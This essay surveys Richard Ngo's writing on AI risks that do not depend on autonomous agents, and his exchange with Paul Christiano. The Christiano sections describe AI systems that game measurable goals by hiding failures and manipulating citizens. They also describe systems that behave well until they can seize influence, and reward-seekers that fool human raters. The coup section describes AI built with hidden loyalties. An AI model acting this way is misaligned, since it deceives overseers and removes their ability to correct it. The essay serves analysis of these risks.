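# Richard Ngo on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI systems

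## What the post asks and what it claims

"Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI" is an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. It appeared in January 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe assumes a machine that outthinks humans in every field, acts on its own initiative and has the wrong goals. Ngo asks which serious dangers remain without that assumption. He considers several candidates, including dictatorship, war between great powers, manipulation and the mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, and he takes some much more seriously than others.

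Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, then worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's London AI lab, until about 2020. He later said on the podcast Manifold that he had found people more confused than he expected about basic matters, such as what anyone means by artificial general intelligence and what the arguments about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) rest on. He left DeepMind and spent a year at Cambridge on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning. According to 80,000 Hours, he dropped it in 2021 to research AI governance at OpenAI. He has since resigned and works independently.

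Ngo's January 2021 essay follows a longer report, *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), whose introduction went up on the Alignment Forum on 28 September 2020. In the report, he made the best case he could that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. He was dissatisfied with the existing arguments. When he shared the report more widely that October, he explained that the early ones fitted modern machine learning poorly and the recent ones were scattered and brief. The report defends only one route to disaster, through autonomous agents, and the essay is about the other routes.

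### Narrow, general, agentic, misaligned

A narrow AI does well only in a limited domain, usually the one its developers trained it on. When discussing the essay, Ngo uses the example of Facebook's newsfeed, which ranks posts and can do nothing else. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that within one domain a system can memorise rules of thumb, or hold all the information it needs in the numerical weights of its neural network, and never has to handle anything really new.

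Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can. It is like a capable new employee who can do an unfamiliar job alone after watching someone do it twice. In the 2020 report, Ngo similarly distinguished systems that do well because someone optimised them for each task from systems that can take on new tasks with little or no specific training. He does not claim that the concept is precise. He told AXRP that researchers know roughly what general intelligence looks like but don't understand how it works, and compared them to people in the early industrial revolution, who harnessed energy on a huge scale before anyone had an exact concept of it.

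An agentic AI uses a model of the world to plan and act over time in pursuit of goals. A self-driving car is agentic to a modest degree, since it predicts what the traffic will do and keeps revising its course until it reaches its destination. The newsfeed, by contrast, may leave a country more polarised without any part of it planning that outcome.

The car is also narrow, so a system can be both narrow and agentic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives autonomous driving as a case of a narrow system in an agentic setting, and proposes a system of the opposite kind, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would predict whether an action proposed by another AI could cause harm. Ngo tends not to separate the two properties, and his account of generality suggests why. In the interview, he listed three marks of generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning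 a new task from a few demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. The last is a large part of what makes something an agent, so for Ngo "narrow" and "non-agentic" naturally go together. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in his dispute with Ngo, regards both properties as irrelevant.

A misaligned system pursues goals that conflict with what its designers, its users or humanity want. For example, delivery software that meets its punctuality target by marking parcels as delivered before the van arrives is misaligned, because it succeeds at something nobody wanted. Ngo also applies the word to people, writing of elites who are misaligned with humanity as a whole.

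### The second species argument

The argument of the 2020 report takes its name from a comparison between species. Humans control the Earth because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and other apes have no say in the matter. If AI systems came to surpass humans at the tasks by which humans keep that control, and did not want to obey, humanity would drop to second place and could lose its power to shape a worthwhile future. At the end of *AGI safety from first principles* Ngo lays the argument out in steps:

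1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, meaning much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will by default conflict with what humans want.
4. Such AIs will therefore gain power over humanity's future.

Ngo gives reasons for the argument's middle claims. Many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and a goal that a system picks up on small tasks will sometimes generalise into a larger one. Human desires are complex and nuanced, and existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are not good enough to capture them. Ngo called the argument as a whole plausible.

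The argument that AI might take over depends on agency, so it does not apply to a newsfeed, which does not try to take over anything. A world full of powerful newsfeeds, targeting systems and surveillance tools would still not necessarily be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates cognitive capability from agency and treats neither as a general measure of danger. A model that only produces text can have a large influence if people or other software act on what it writes, and a fairly limited system can become highly consequential if it is used everywhere or fills a critical role. These points concern what is possible. Whether any such harm could be as grave as the loss of human control has to be argued separately for each danger.

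The question also matters because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats narrowness as a safety measure. An agent too limited to escape human control might be safe to operate, although several such agents could still collude. Ngo asks what could still go badly wrong if the measure works and no machine ever tries to seize power.

Ngo told AXRP that he largely deferred to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy, that put the median date for AGI at around 2045 or 2050. On that timeline, the world would have decades of increasingly powerful systems before any were general.

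### Five concerns

Ngo opens the essay with a list of worries that other people have raised about advanced AI:

1. Power might become concentrated in the hands of agentic AGIs that are badly misaligned with humanity.
2. AI might allow human elites, themselves misaligned with the rest of humanity, to gather power on a scale without precedent.
3. Competition might push institutions into using narrow, non-agentic systems trained on easily measured targets, until the damage amounts to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".
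4. AI might make catastrophic conflicts easier to start or more likely.
5. AIs might matter morally, and people might treat them badly.

Ngo sets aside the concern about AGIs, which is the second species argument, because he had just written a report on it. Nothing in the essay suggests that he had come to think the argument weaker. The worry about elites is nearly the same, except that elites rather than AGIs would hold the power, so the word "misaligned" fits both.

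Ngo thinks economic inequality alone would probably not stop moral progress under a somewhat democratic rule of law, but that a small group with a decisive lead in AI might be able to keep power indefinitely. He says he is "highly skeptical" of the slow-rolling catastrophe. He thinks great power war is the most pressing of the structural dangers and considers emotional manipulation a serious concern, but he expects people to cope with AI-driven addiction and with the failure of centralised services such as the electrical grid. He also expects people to build AI systems capable of suffering eventually, and thinks people may exploit these systems on a scale comparable to factory farming, though he finds several of the premises confusing.

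The essay's title fits these cases only loosely. When Ngo discusses elites, he asks whether any human skills will keep their value after AGI arrives, so he is not confining himself to narrow systems. When he discusses mistreatment, he includes digital copies of human minds, which would be as general and as agentic as the people they copy. None of the arguments depends on an AI seeking power for itself. A ruling group, a hostile state or a propagandist uses the technology, competition between institutions drives its use, or the AI is the one that suffers. Ngo's opening paragraphs describe the subject more accurately, as risks that do not depend on thinking of AIs as autonomous agents with general capabilities.

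Ngo's essay explores possible risks from narrow AI without arguing that the danger is grave. He warns near the start that everything in it is very speculative, and says he had seen few explorations of these concerns and mainly wanted to get a sense of the topic. He offers no probabilities or experiments, and reasons instead from history, economics and what he expects people to do once a harm becomes obvious. In the section on the slow-rolling catastrophe, which deals most directly with narrow systems, he argues against the danger. He expects such systems to bring benefits, including better search and translation, faster science and more personal education, and he doubts that they could do what the catastrophe would require.

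### Two versions of the text

Ngo also partly retracted that section. The slow-rolling catastrophe is Christiano's idea, and Christiano replied beneath the essay that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. On the Alignment Forum, Ngo kept the section and added a note to the opening list saying that he had apparently misread Christiano's intention, no longer fully endorsed the section, and was keeping it for reference. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, he deleted the section and its entry in the list. That copy has four concerns instead of five and refers readers to the Alignment Forum for the missing text and the long exchange with Christiano.

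The deletion removed roughly half of the essay and left a broken reference. In the passage on propaganda, Ngo refers to punishments for corporations that he discussed "in the previous section", but in the shorter version that section doesn't mention them. The deleted half also contained most of his doubts, so he will seem more worried to someone who reads only the Effective Altruism Forum copy. In the note, Ngo explains that he had misinterpreted Christiano. This doesn't show that he changed his mind about narrow systems, because it leaves open whether his objections hold against the position he thought he was attacking.

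### Four questions

Both versions end in the same place. After what he calls a preliminary exploration, Ngo writes that he is leaning towards thinking about the risks of advanced narrow, non-agentic AI through four questions:

1. What raises the chance of global totalitarianism?
2. What raises the chance of conflict between great powers?
3. What makes the misuse of AI more likely, or more harmful when it happens?
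4. To what harms might morally relevant AIs, or digital emulations of humans, be vulnerable?

Ngo turns the worry about elites into a question about totalitarianism and splits the worry about conflict into questions about war and misuse. None of the questions is about easily measured goals, even in the version that still includes the section on them, so his partial retraction did not affect his conclusion.

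In the question about AIs and emulations, a being is morally relevant if its welfare counts for its own sake, and an emulation, or "em", is a simulation of a human mind running on a computer. Ngo finds ems easier to reason about than other digital minds because they would start out so similar to people. But ems are vulnerable because others can copy, edit and delete them. Legal rights like those of humans would be hard to enforce unless someone closely monitored all the hardware able to run an em, and whoever controls the hardware controls every em on it. Once most people were ems, a computer virus could threaten humanity's existence. Ngo also discusses a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, in which economic pressure gradually strips ems of traits that people today would value in their successors. Ngo doubts the details but accepts that copying and editing would undermine many of the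 safeguards that now keep a civilisation's values from changing drastically.

He reaches fewer conclusions about AIs that are unlike any human. It seems intuitive to him that a conscious AI would deserve moral weight, but he does not know how anyone could tell which AIs are conscious, or even what it would mean for a system so different from living creatures to feel good or bad.

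## Power, persuasion and dependence without autonomous agents

### Inequality and permanent dictatorship

Ngo begins his argument about elites with the last few centuries, when the treatment of slaves, women, non-Europeans and animals improved even though all of them started with little power. He thinks most of these gains came from the moral concerns of people who already held power, backed by public feeling in wealthy countries. He doubts that they came about because mistreating these groups had become less worthwhile for the powerful. Ending the slave trade, for example, was very expensive for Britain, as the Civil War was for the United States. He says anti-colonial movements may be an exception, though he thinks public opposition to harming peaceful protesters mattered there too.

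Ngo identifies a steep rise in economic inequality as one thing that could stop public moral pressure from working. Most people today can earn a living from their skills. The industrial revolution automated much physical labour, but human intellectual skills became more valuable. Horses, which could offer only physical labour, lost nearly all their economic value, and after AGI humans might be in the same position. Ngo expects social skills to hold their value even if machines can copy them, because people care about dealing with other people. He also expects the world to become much richer, so that almost everyone gains in absolute terms for a while, and he thinks the poor can push the rich to share as long as they keep roughly the political power they have now.

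If that last condition fails, a small group with a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to overpower everyone else) might rule indefinitely. The more the group relies on AI to keep control, the fewer people it needs, and in the extreme case one immortal dictator rules the whole world. Ngo adds that a ruler nobody could overthrow could get away with much worse behaviour than most dictators, and gives North Korea as an example.

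Ngo says little about how a group would get that far. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how it could happen. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AI could remove this check if a leader openly replaced staff with systems that obey only the leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers as tensions rise with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots will sometimes obey an illegal order.

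The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have one generation of systems build hidden loyalty into the next, and so on, until the armed forces relied on systems with that loyalty. In April 2025, Forethought believed this would be very hard to do unnoticed, but expected it to become much easier once AI systems do the research that human staff do now. Finally, a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack military networks or plan a conventional coup. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

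The argument rests entirely on scenarios, which show that such a coup is conceivable but are much weaker evidence of how likely one is. The systems are also not narrow, since Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development, and most of its military scenarios need fully autonomous robots. As in Ngo's argument, the danger does not require an AI that seeks power. Solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger, because a developer could align a system with one person instead of with the public.

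Forethought's account also challenges Ngo's view that inequality is survivable. Ngo treats losing economic value and losing political power as separate events, and thinks people could live with the first if they avoided the second. But if power is spread out because rulers need other people's work, then automation that removes people's economic value also weakens their influence over government. Ngo could reply that elites have often made large sacrifices for moral reasons without being forced to. That may be true, but those elites still depended on other people to work and fight for them, so these cases don't show how far moral concern would go without that dependence.

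Ngo and Forethought also differ on remedies. Ngo expects the most effective approach to be applying existing protections, such as laws against mass surveillance, to new uses of AI. Forethought asks for audits that look for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no single person may direct enough of it to stage a coup. If Forethought is right about the mechanism, existing protections are not enough, because a surveillance law would do little about a robot army with a hidden loyalty.

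### Why persuasion suits narrow systems

Manipulation fits the title of Ngo's essay better than dictatorship does, because he thinks a narrow system could be good at it. He gives three reasons. Feedback is plentiful, since there are many people and they can report in detail how something affected them. The task is fairly isolated, because changing one person's mind depends little on events elsewhere. And human psychology is fairly stable, so old data stay useful. Ngo expects such a system to be good at emotional manipulation and subtle persuasion, especially of people who are off their guard, but he does not assume it could win arguments in general. The most effective form might be an AI that talks to its target directly and chooses its own face and voice.

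Ngo distinguishes AI propaganda, which is weaker persuasion of a whole population, from AI mind-hacking, which is stronger persuasion of a chosen individual. A political campaign might use propaganda, while an interest group might use mind-hacking to make a particular politician do what the group wants.

Ngo is fairly hopeful about stopping mind-hacking. He expects elites to act promptly because they are the most valuable targets, and he thinks governments will quickly ban the most direct forms. Enforcing a ban requires detecting mind-hacking. Tools for telling fake video callers from real ones will probably lag behind the fakes, but an AI that is hacking someone's mind has to do something unusual at some point, and software could flag that or monitor the victim's mental state. Protective tools might become as common as spam filters, although Ngo is not sure that defending against mind-hacking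 will be as easy as defending against spam.

Propaganda would be much harder to suppress, and its audience is less informed and less likely to take precautions. Ngo thinks it would mainly make totalitarian takeovers more likely, by polarising people and stirring up emotions that someone could use to justify extreme actions.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), published two months before Ngo's essay, covers the same subject at more length, and Ngo commented on a draft. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists audience-analysis software, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, coaches that advise a human persuader, and drugs that make people suggestible. He notes that many of these already exist in a weak form and could get much better before anyone builds AGI. He expects slow progress and improving defences, but also a real, though not massive, decline in how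 well societies reason together. He thinks movements would use the tools both to strengthen their members' beliefs and to win converts, which would probably lead to fewer and more powerful ideologies. A reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became "stickier", which would also make reasonable debate harder.

Kokotajlo's subtitle was *AI takeover without AGI or agency?*, and the same reader asked what his argument had to do with AI takeover. Kokotajlo answered that the phrase "was a mistake in retrospect". He still thought an ideology that used AI to conquer the world might count as an odd case of takeover, since machines would be bossing people around without being agents, but he said he did not care much about the label. Apart from the label, his argument is close to Ngo's, because in both the harm comes from people using a tool on other people or on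 themselves.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes tries to specify how strong the persuasion would have to be. The piece draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman and on help from Ngo. Barnes defines persuasion as highly competent if people who know they are talking to an AI, and know it may be lying, have about an even chance of trusting it over other sources for at least the next few days. Barnes also describes two weaker cases that develop over a longer period. A companion bot would influence its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner does. An assistant bot would be so reliable on everyday matters that its user lets it filter the news.

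Barnes gave highly competent persuasion a 15% chance, and each bot a 30% chance, of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning, but called these "very made-up numbers". At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations, which supports Ngo's point about feedback. However, our ancestors probably faced strong evolutionary pressure to avoid being manipulated, so there should not be many easy tricks left. Barnes guessed that the persuasion problem was perhaps a tenth the size of the standard danger from misaligned AI.

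### Experiments on political persuasion

Ngo, Kokotajlo and Barnes had little direct evidence about AI. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published two large sets of experiments on the same day. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had about 77,000 British adults each chat with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

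One part of the study comes close to directly testing Ngo's point about feedback. The researchers trained a model on some 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot then generated at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added about 2.3 points for open models and brought a small one up to the level of an older GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, the average gain was well under a point. Feedback does help, and it could give a group with little money a capable persuader, but at this scale it produced nothing like control over people's minds.

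The chatbots also persuaded people in a way Ngo had not predicted. They did best when told to supply facts and evidence. They did worse when told to appeal to people's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a technique built on sympathetic listening, than when simply told to be persuasive. Giving them personal information about the listener never added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to individual Americans were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The facts the chatbots supplied were often wrong, and the March GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it concentrated on information. The false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

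In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a bot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points the other way. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. As Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would carry over to a real campaign. The results do suggest that being on guard gives people only limited protection.

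*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose and researched their topics beforehand. Before a second attempt, many of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

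| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' views (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity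 increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners again, five to ten months after they had discussed the political issues. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the charity experiment.

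Of the risks Ngo describes, these results come closest to AI propaganda. They show modest shifts across large samples of ordinary people, from a technique that would be cheap to repeat. But the researchers paid people to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues had warned in 2025 that few people may choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot. Nobody measured the consequence Ngo feared, a public so polarised that it accepts extreme actions. The experiments also do not show mind-hacking, since no model manipulated a powerful person into a damaging decision, knowing more about the listener made little difference, and the most anyone gave away was £1. Because the persuaders were general-purpose language models, the results do not confirm that a narrow system would be enough. They do show that persuasion on this scale needs no long-term plan, since each model's task was limited to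 one conversation.

The decay over several months may not be very reassuring because, as Barnes pointed out, a persuader doesn't have to convert someone permanently if the person keeps coming back before the effect wears off. The experiments measured the effect of single conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated ones would sustain or compound it.

Evidence on the defences Ngo expected is mixed. Listeners in the 2026 experiments were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. Distrust of the speaker's politics may be a stronger defence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and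 was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. But ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so people who distrust a chatbot may reject its accurate corrections as well as its propaganda.

### Addiction, companions and shared infrastructure

Ngo is less worried about addiction. Narrow AI already makes social media more addictive, and he considers what would happen if social media became as addictive as heroin. Many people avoid heroin because they know what it does, and he expects similar knowledge about AI to spread, along with tools such as website blockers. AI-driven addiction could be a large public health problem without being a catastrophe.

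He is less sure whether it would be bad for people to find AI friends and partners more satisfying than human ones. He calls this a tricky moral question, but says it would open up more powerful ways to manipulate people. Barnes's companion bot would manipulate users through their emotional bond with it. The assistant bot would gain influence by being useful, so it could also reach people who don't want an artificial friend.

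Ngo also considers what could happen if, for efficiency, a single AI system ran a service such as the internet or the electrical grid. A bug or virus could then do enormous damage. He thinks normal mechanisms will handle this predictable problem, especially since people already distrust AI and doubt its robustness. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that someone might deliberately use AI to take control of such services or manipulate stock markets. The commenter, who admitted to knowing nothing about markets, cited the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators brought in new rules, but these proved inadequate in August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged sharply from the value of their assets.

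The example counts against Ngo's confidence, because the normal mechanisms had five years to work on a known problem and still fell short. But neither crash came close to a global catastrophe, and regulators were able to try again after each. The commenter's point about deliberate attacks is harder to dismiss, because Ngo's answer covers accidents, and an attacker can look for whatever weakness the latest rules left open.

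### Digital minds

The last danger on Ngo's list is to the AIs themselves. He worries that AIs capable of suffering might be more economically useful than AIs that are not, which would give companies a reason to run them in enormous numbers. He does not assume that their owners would be cruel. Factory farming grew in a similar way, since farmers wanted cheap meat and animals suffered as a result.

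Ngo's account of moral progress complicates the comparison. He lists animals among the groups whose treatment has improved even though they had no power to demand it, yet he also uses modern farming as his example of exploitation on an industrial scale. Both can be true, because concern for animals has grown while the number of animals in factory farms has become very large. This suggests that the public might come to sympathize with digital minds, but too weakly to outweigh the profits from exploiting them. Sympathy would also be harder to arouse for digital minds than for animals, since almost nobody doubts that a pig can suffer, while Ngo doesn't know how anyone could tell whether an AI can.

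## The dispute with Paul Christiano over easily measured goals

Christiano described the slow-rolling catastrophe in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). He assumed that researchers would fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He doubted that even this failure would look like a malicious machine catching its creators by surprise.

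### Christiano's scenario

Easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has to understand the problem, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources.

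In Christiano's law enforcement example, AI systems reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. Eventually they do this by creating a false sense of security, hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Companies that pursue profit likewise end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. As the system grows more complex, improving them also becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that work to AI systems that themselves pursue some easily measured goal. Most people are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. People may never all agree that the world has gone off course, but they gradually lose any real ability to set its direction.

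In the second part of the post, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that is the best way to gain influence, and stop when a war, cyberattack or other shock makes it impossible for humans to recover. Christiano calls the gradual ending "going out with a whimper" and the sudden one "going out with a bang". He expects the real outcome to be a mix of the two.

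### Ngo's objections

Ngo thinks such an exceptional claim needs exceptional evidence. In January 2021, he could point to only half a blog post by Christiano and a follow-up by Sam Clarke (2020), *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*. He also thinks the claim goes against the normal expectations that new technology does more good than harm and that people will stop uses of it that are bad for humanity. He admits that the second expectation is less reliable, but thinks an unprecedented harm should provoke more opposition than any before it.

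Ngo divides Christiano's argument into four premises:

1. The problems in Christiano's examples are plausible.
2. These problems will amplify existing pressures that favour easily measured goals.
3. States that try to slow the process down will fall behind economically and militarily.
4. The system will become too complex for humans to correct, and the attempts to correct it will themselves pursue easily measured goals.

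Ngo's main objection is to Christiano's examples. To learn extortion by trial and error, a system would need feedback on whether a particular threat leads to an arrest several months later. A policing system that hid its failures would have to keep surveys and studies from exposing them, and defeat the people who objected. To push even a simple measure to an extreme against creative human opposition, a system must account for many things that are hard to measure. Ngo thinks this requires reasoning about as powerful and general as a human's, which he doesn't expect from narrow systems.

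This gives Christiano a dilemma. If the systems are narrow, they can't do what the story requires. If they are general, their developers should be able to teach them vague goals, just as people can follow loosely worded instructions and learn a new task from a few examples. Christiano would then have to explain why a system flexible enough to be dangerous couldn't also learn the subtle behaviour needed to be beneficial. He could answer that the system learns the wrong goals early on and then deceives people or resists correction, but that is the familiar danger from misaligned, agentic AGI rather than a separate danger from easily measured goals.

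Ngo also doubts that the pressure towards measurable goals is strong. He can't see why a police department would give AI systems enough power to deceive and coerce people against the department's own wishes. Most important institutions seem to him almost immune to optimisation, and he would be happy if voters started scrutinising laws at all. The largest technology companies hold huge cash reserves, so competition does not force them to maximise profit, and governments can punish them for serious harm. He thinks economies grow mainly through innovation, which is hard to measure. A long technological stagnation might change this, but it would be odd to expect one during rapid progress in AI.

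He is less certain about rivalry between states. In 2021, he thought the United States did not seem very worried about falling behind China. He also thought that even in a new cold war, military advantage would probably depend on a few crucial technologies and would not require reshaping all of society. Christiano replied that falling behind China ranked high among American policymakers' concerns, especially in defence.

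Ngo argues that an automated economy would in some ways be easier to understand than today's, because officials could track many more measures and analyse them with better tools. For its complexity to be a threat, people would have to be so confused that they failed to notice a disaster. He also asks what would make the system as a whole pursue one measurable goal. Politicians don't even try very hard to maximise GDP, and the effects of millions of systems with different simple goals might mostly cancel out.

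### Christiano's reply

In the comments beneath *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano said that narrowness and agency were mostly independent of whether a system optimises for something easy to measure. Ngo asked whether the systems in the first part of Christiano's post, like those in the second, understood the world in detail and adapted their behaviour to reach goals. Christiano said they did. In his story, the developers use trial and error because they do not understand their systems. They choose among them by results, and the system they choose may understand perfectly well what it is doing.

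This removes half of the dilemma, because Christiano accepts that the systems need general reasoning. The objection then depends entirely on the other half, which is weaker because a system can understand a vague goal without being motivated to pursue it. Christiano made this point when Ngo compared AI systems to humans learning new concepts, replying that the question was what humans are motivated to do.

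Clarke had also taken the first part to be about narrow or non-agentic systems, but later corrected this in a comment. Both parts, he wrote, are versions of the second species argument. In the gradual story the systems learn to pursue an easily measured objective, and in the sudden one they learn to seek influence. In another comment, Clarke said he could imagine someone making a case for takeover by narrow systems with goals, but saw no case for takeover by systems without goals. On his corrected reading, the slow-rolling catastrophe is part of the danger from agentic AGIs, which Ngo had set aside at the start of his essay.

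Christiano also agreed that powerful AI would bring large benefits, but thought these benefits did not answer his argument. He argued that human reasoning is now almost the only thing that deliberately steers the future, and that once automated reasoning can do so too, humans will have a smaller share of the influence, even if they are much better off. Ngo replied that someone could have made the same complaint centuries ago about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano answered that people can use physical power equally well for any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may serve some goals better than others. It might be best at pursuing extensions of whatever developers could measure in training, or goals that neural networks happen to learn easily. The comparison with muscle power therefore works only if people can direct AI at what they really want as easily as at what they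 can measure.

Ngo asked about Facebook's newsfeed to find out what Christiano meant by steering. He thought the feed steered the future weakly, towards political polarisation, without being an agent. Christiano said it would steer in a meaningful sense only if it chose its actions because they would increase polarisation in the long run. He said the existing feed steered the world towards polarisation roughly as a toaster steers it towards more toast, and that improving either one would not give it more control over the future. He thought A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions on different users and keeps the one that scores better, came much closer to meaningful steering. If extended to more people and longer periods, it would push the future towards whatever the company was selecting for.

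Christiano added that if everything that steers the future counts as agentic, he was talking about agents, and he agreed that non-agentic reasoning was not concerning. His dispute with Ngo is therefore about what goals general, agentic systems will have, and they disagree very little about the danger from better newsfeeds.

They continued to disagree about competition. Christiano thought organisations with measurable goals would succeed more often and so control a growing share of resources. He did not assume that competition would intensify. Ngo answered that this holds only where success depends on people watching the numbers. He gave the example of a company that maximises revenue growth, which is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano pointed out that long-term survival and profit are also easy to measure, and that companies can use short-term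 figures as steps towards them.

### Why people might not correct the mistake

A commenter asked why people in the gradual story could not keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems with better ones. Christiano thought the problem might be too hard or the effort too poor, since even a billion dollars a year might mostly pay for irrelevant research. His main reason was that there might be too little time. He found it plausible that massive investment would begin only five to ten years before technological change became explosively fast. After that, people might permanently lose the ability to perceive or influence what was happening, while everything still looked fine to them.

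Clarke had tried to fill this gap in 2020. The first part of Christiano's post does not describe AI systems killing everyone, so it would be an existential catastrophe only if something made the bad situation permanent. Clarke suggested that competitors may be unable to agree to hold back, that people who profit may block regulation, and that people may be genuinely unsure whether there is a problem because measures of success are rising. Later, society may be unable to function without the systems, or the systems may resist being changed.

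One of Clarke's precedents is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The precedent shows that a society can lose control of its future through choices that each seem reasonable. It is less useful for judging whether AI systems would behave like the British, who already had aims of their own.

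### Instructions or high ratings

The thread then turned to what a system learns when developers can train it only on fairly short tasks. Christiano called this the key point and said his original post had glossed over it. Ngo argued that developers would teach general reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and then apply it to long ones. He saw little reason for the system to keep a measurable goal when it moved to the long tasks. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing to do with reducing it over ten years, so training on the short task can't determine a long-term goal.

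Christiano saw several ways behaviour might extend from 100 days to 10,000. A system that predicts the near future could apply its predictions repeatedly. A planner that had learned to group seconds into minutes and days into weeks might go on to months and years. A system could also gather money and influence, then switch to the short-term plan it already knew. Training on longer and longer tasks would gradually eliminate the ways of thinking that did not extend. Most of these methods would work equally well for a measurable goal and a good one.

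Ngo expected developers to train AI on a wide range of instructions, so that a general motive to follow instructions would carry over to longer tasks. Christiano answered that such training might instead produce a motive to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly. Someone might, for example, train a language model on written tasks and reward it whenever a human thinks it has succeeded. The two motives lead to the same behaviour if the human always judges correctly, but if the human can be fooled, a system that seeks high ratings makes the task look done instead of doing it.

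Ngo thought a system would more naturally learn to follow instructions than to pursue reward. The system sees the instruction and acts on it but may never see the reward, just as humans evolved without any concept of evolutionary fitness. He also expected it to be bad at fooling people for most of training. He admitted that his argument was weaker where a system could fool people, because deception would then earn more reward. Christiano relied on this point, arguing that a system that ignored what the raters cared about would probably score worse in training. He thought systems were already picking up quirks in how people labelled their answers and could form simple models of their overseers.

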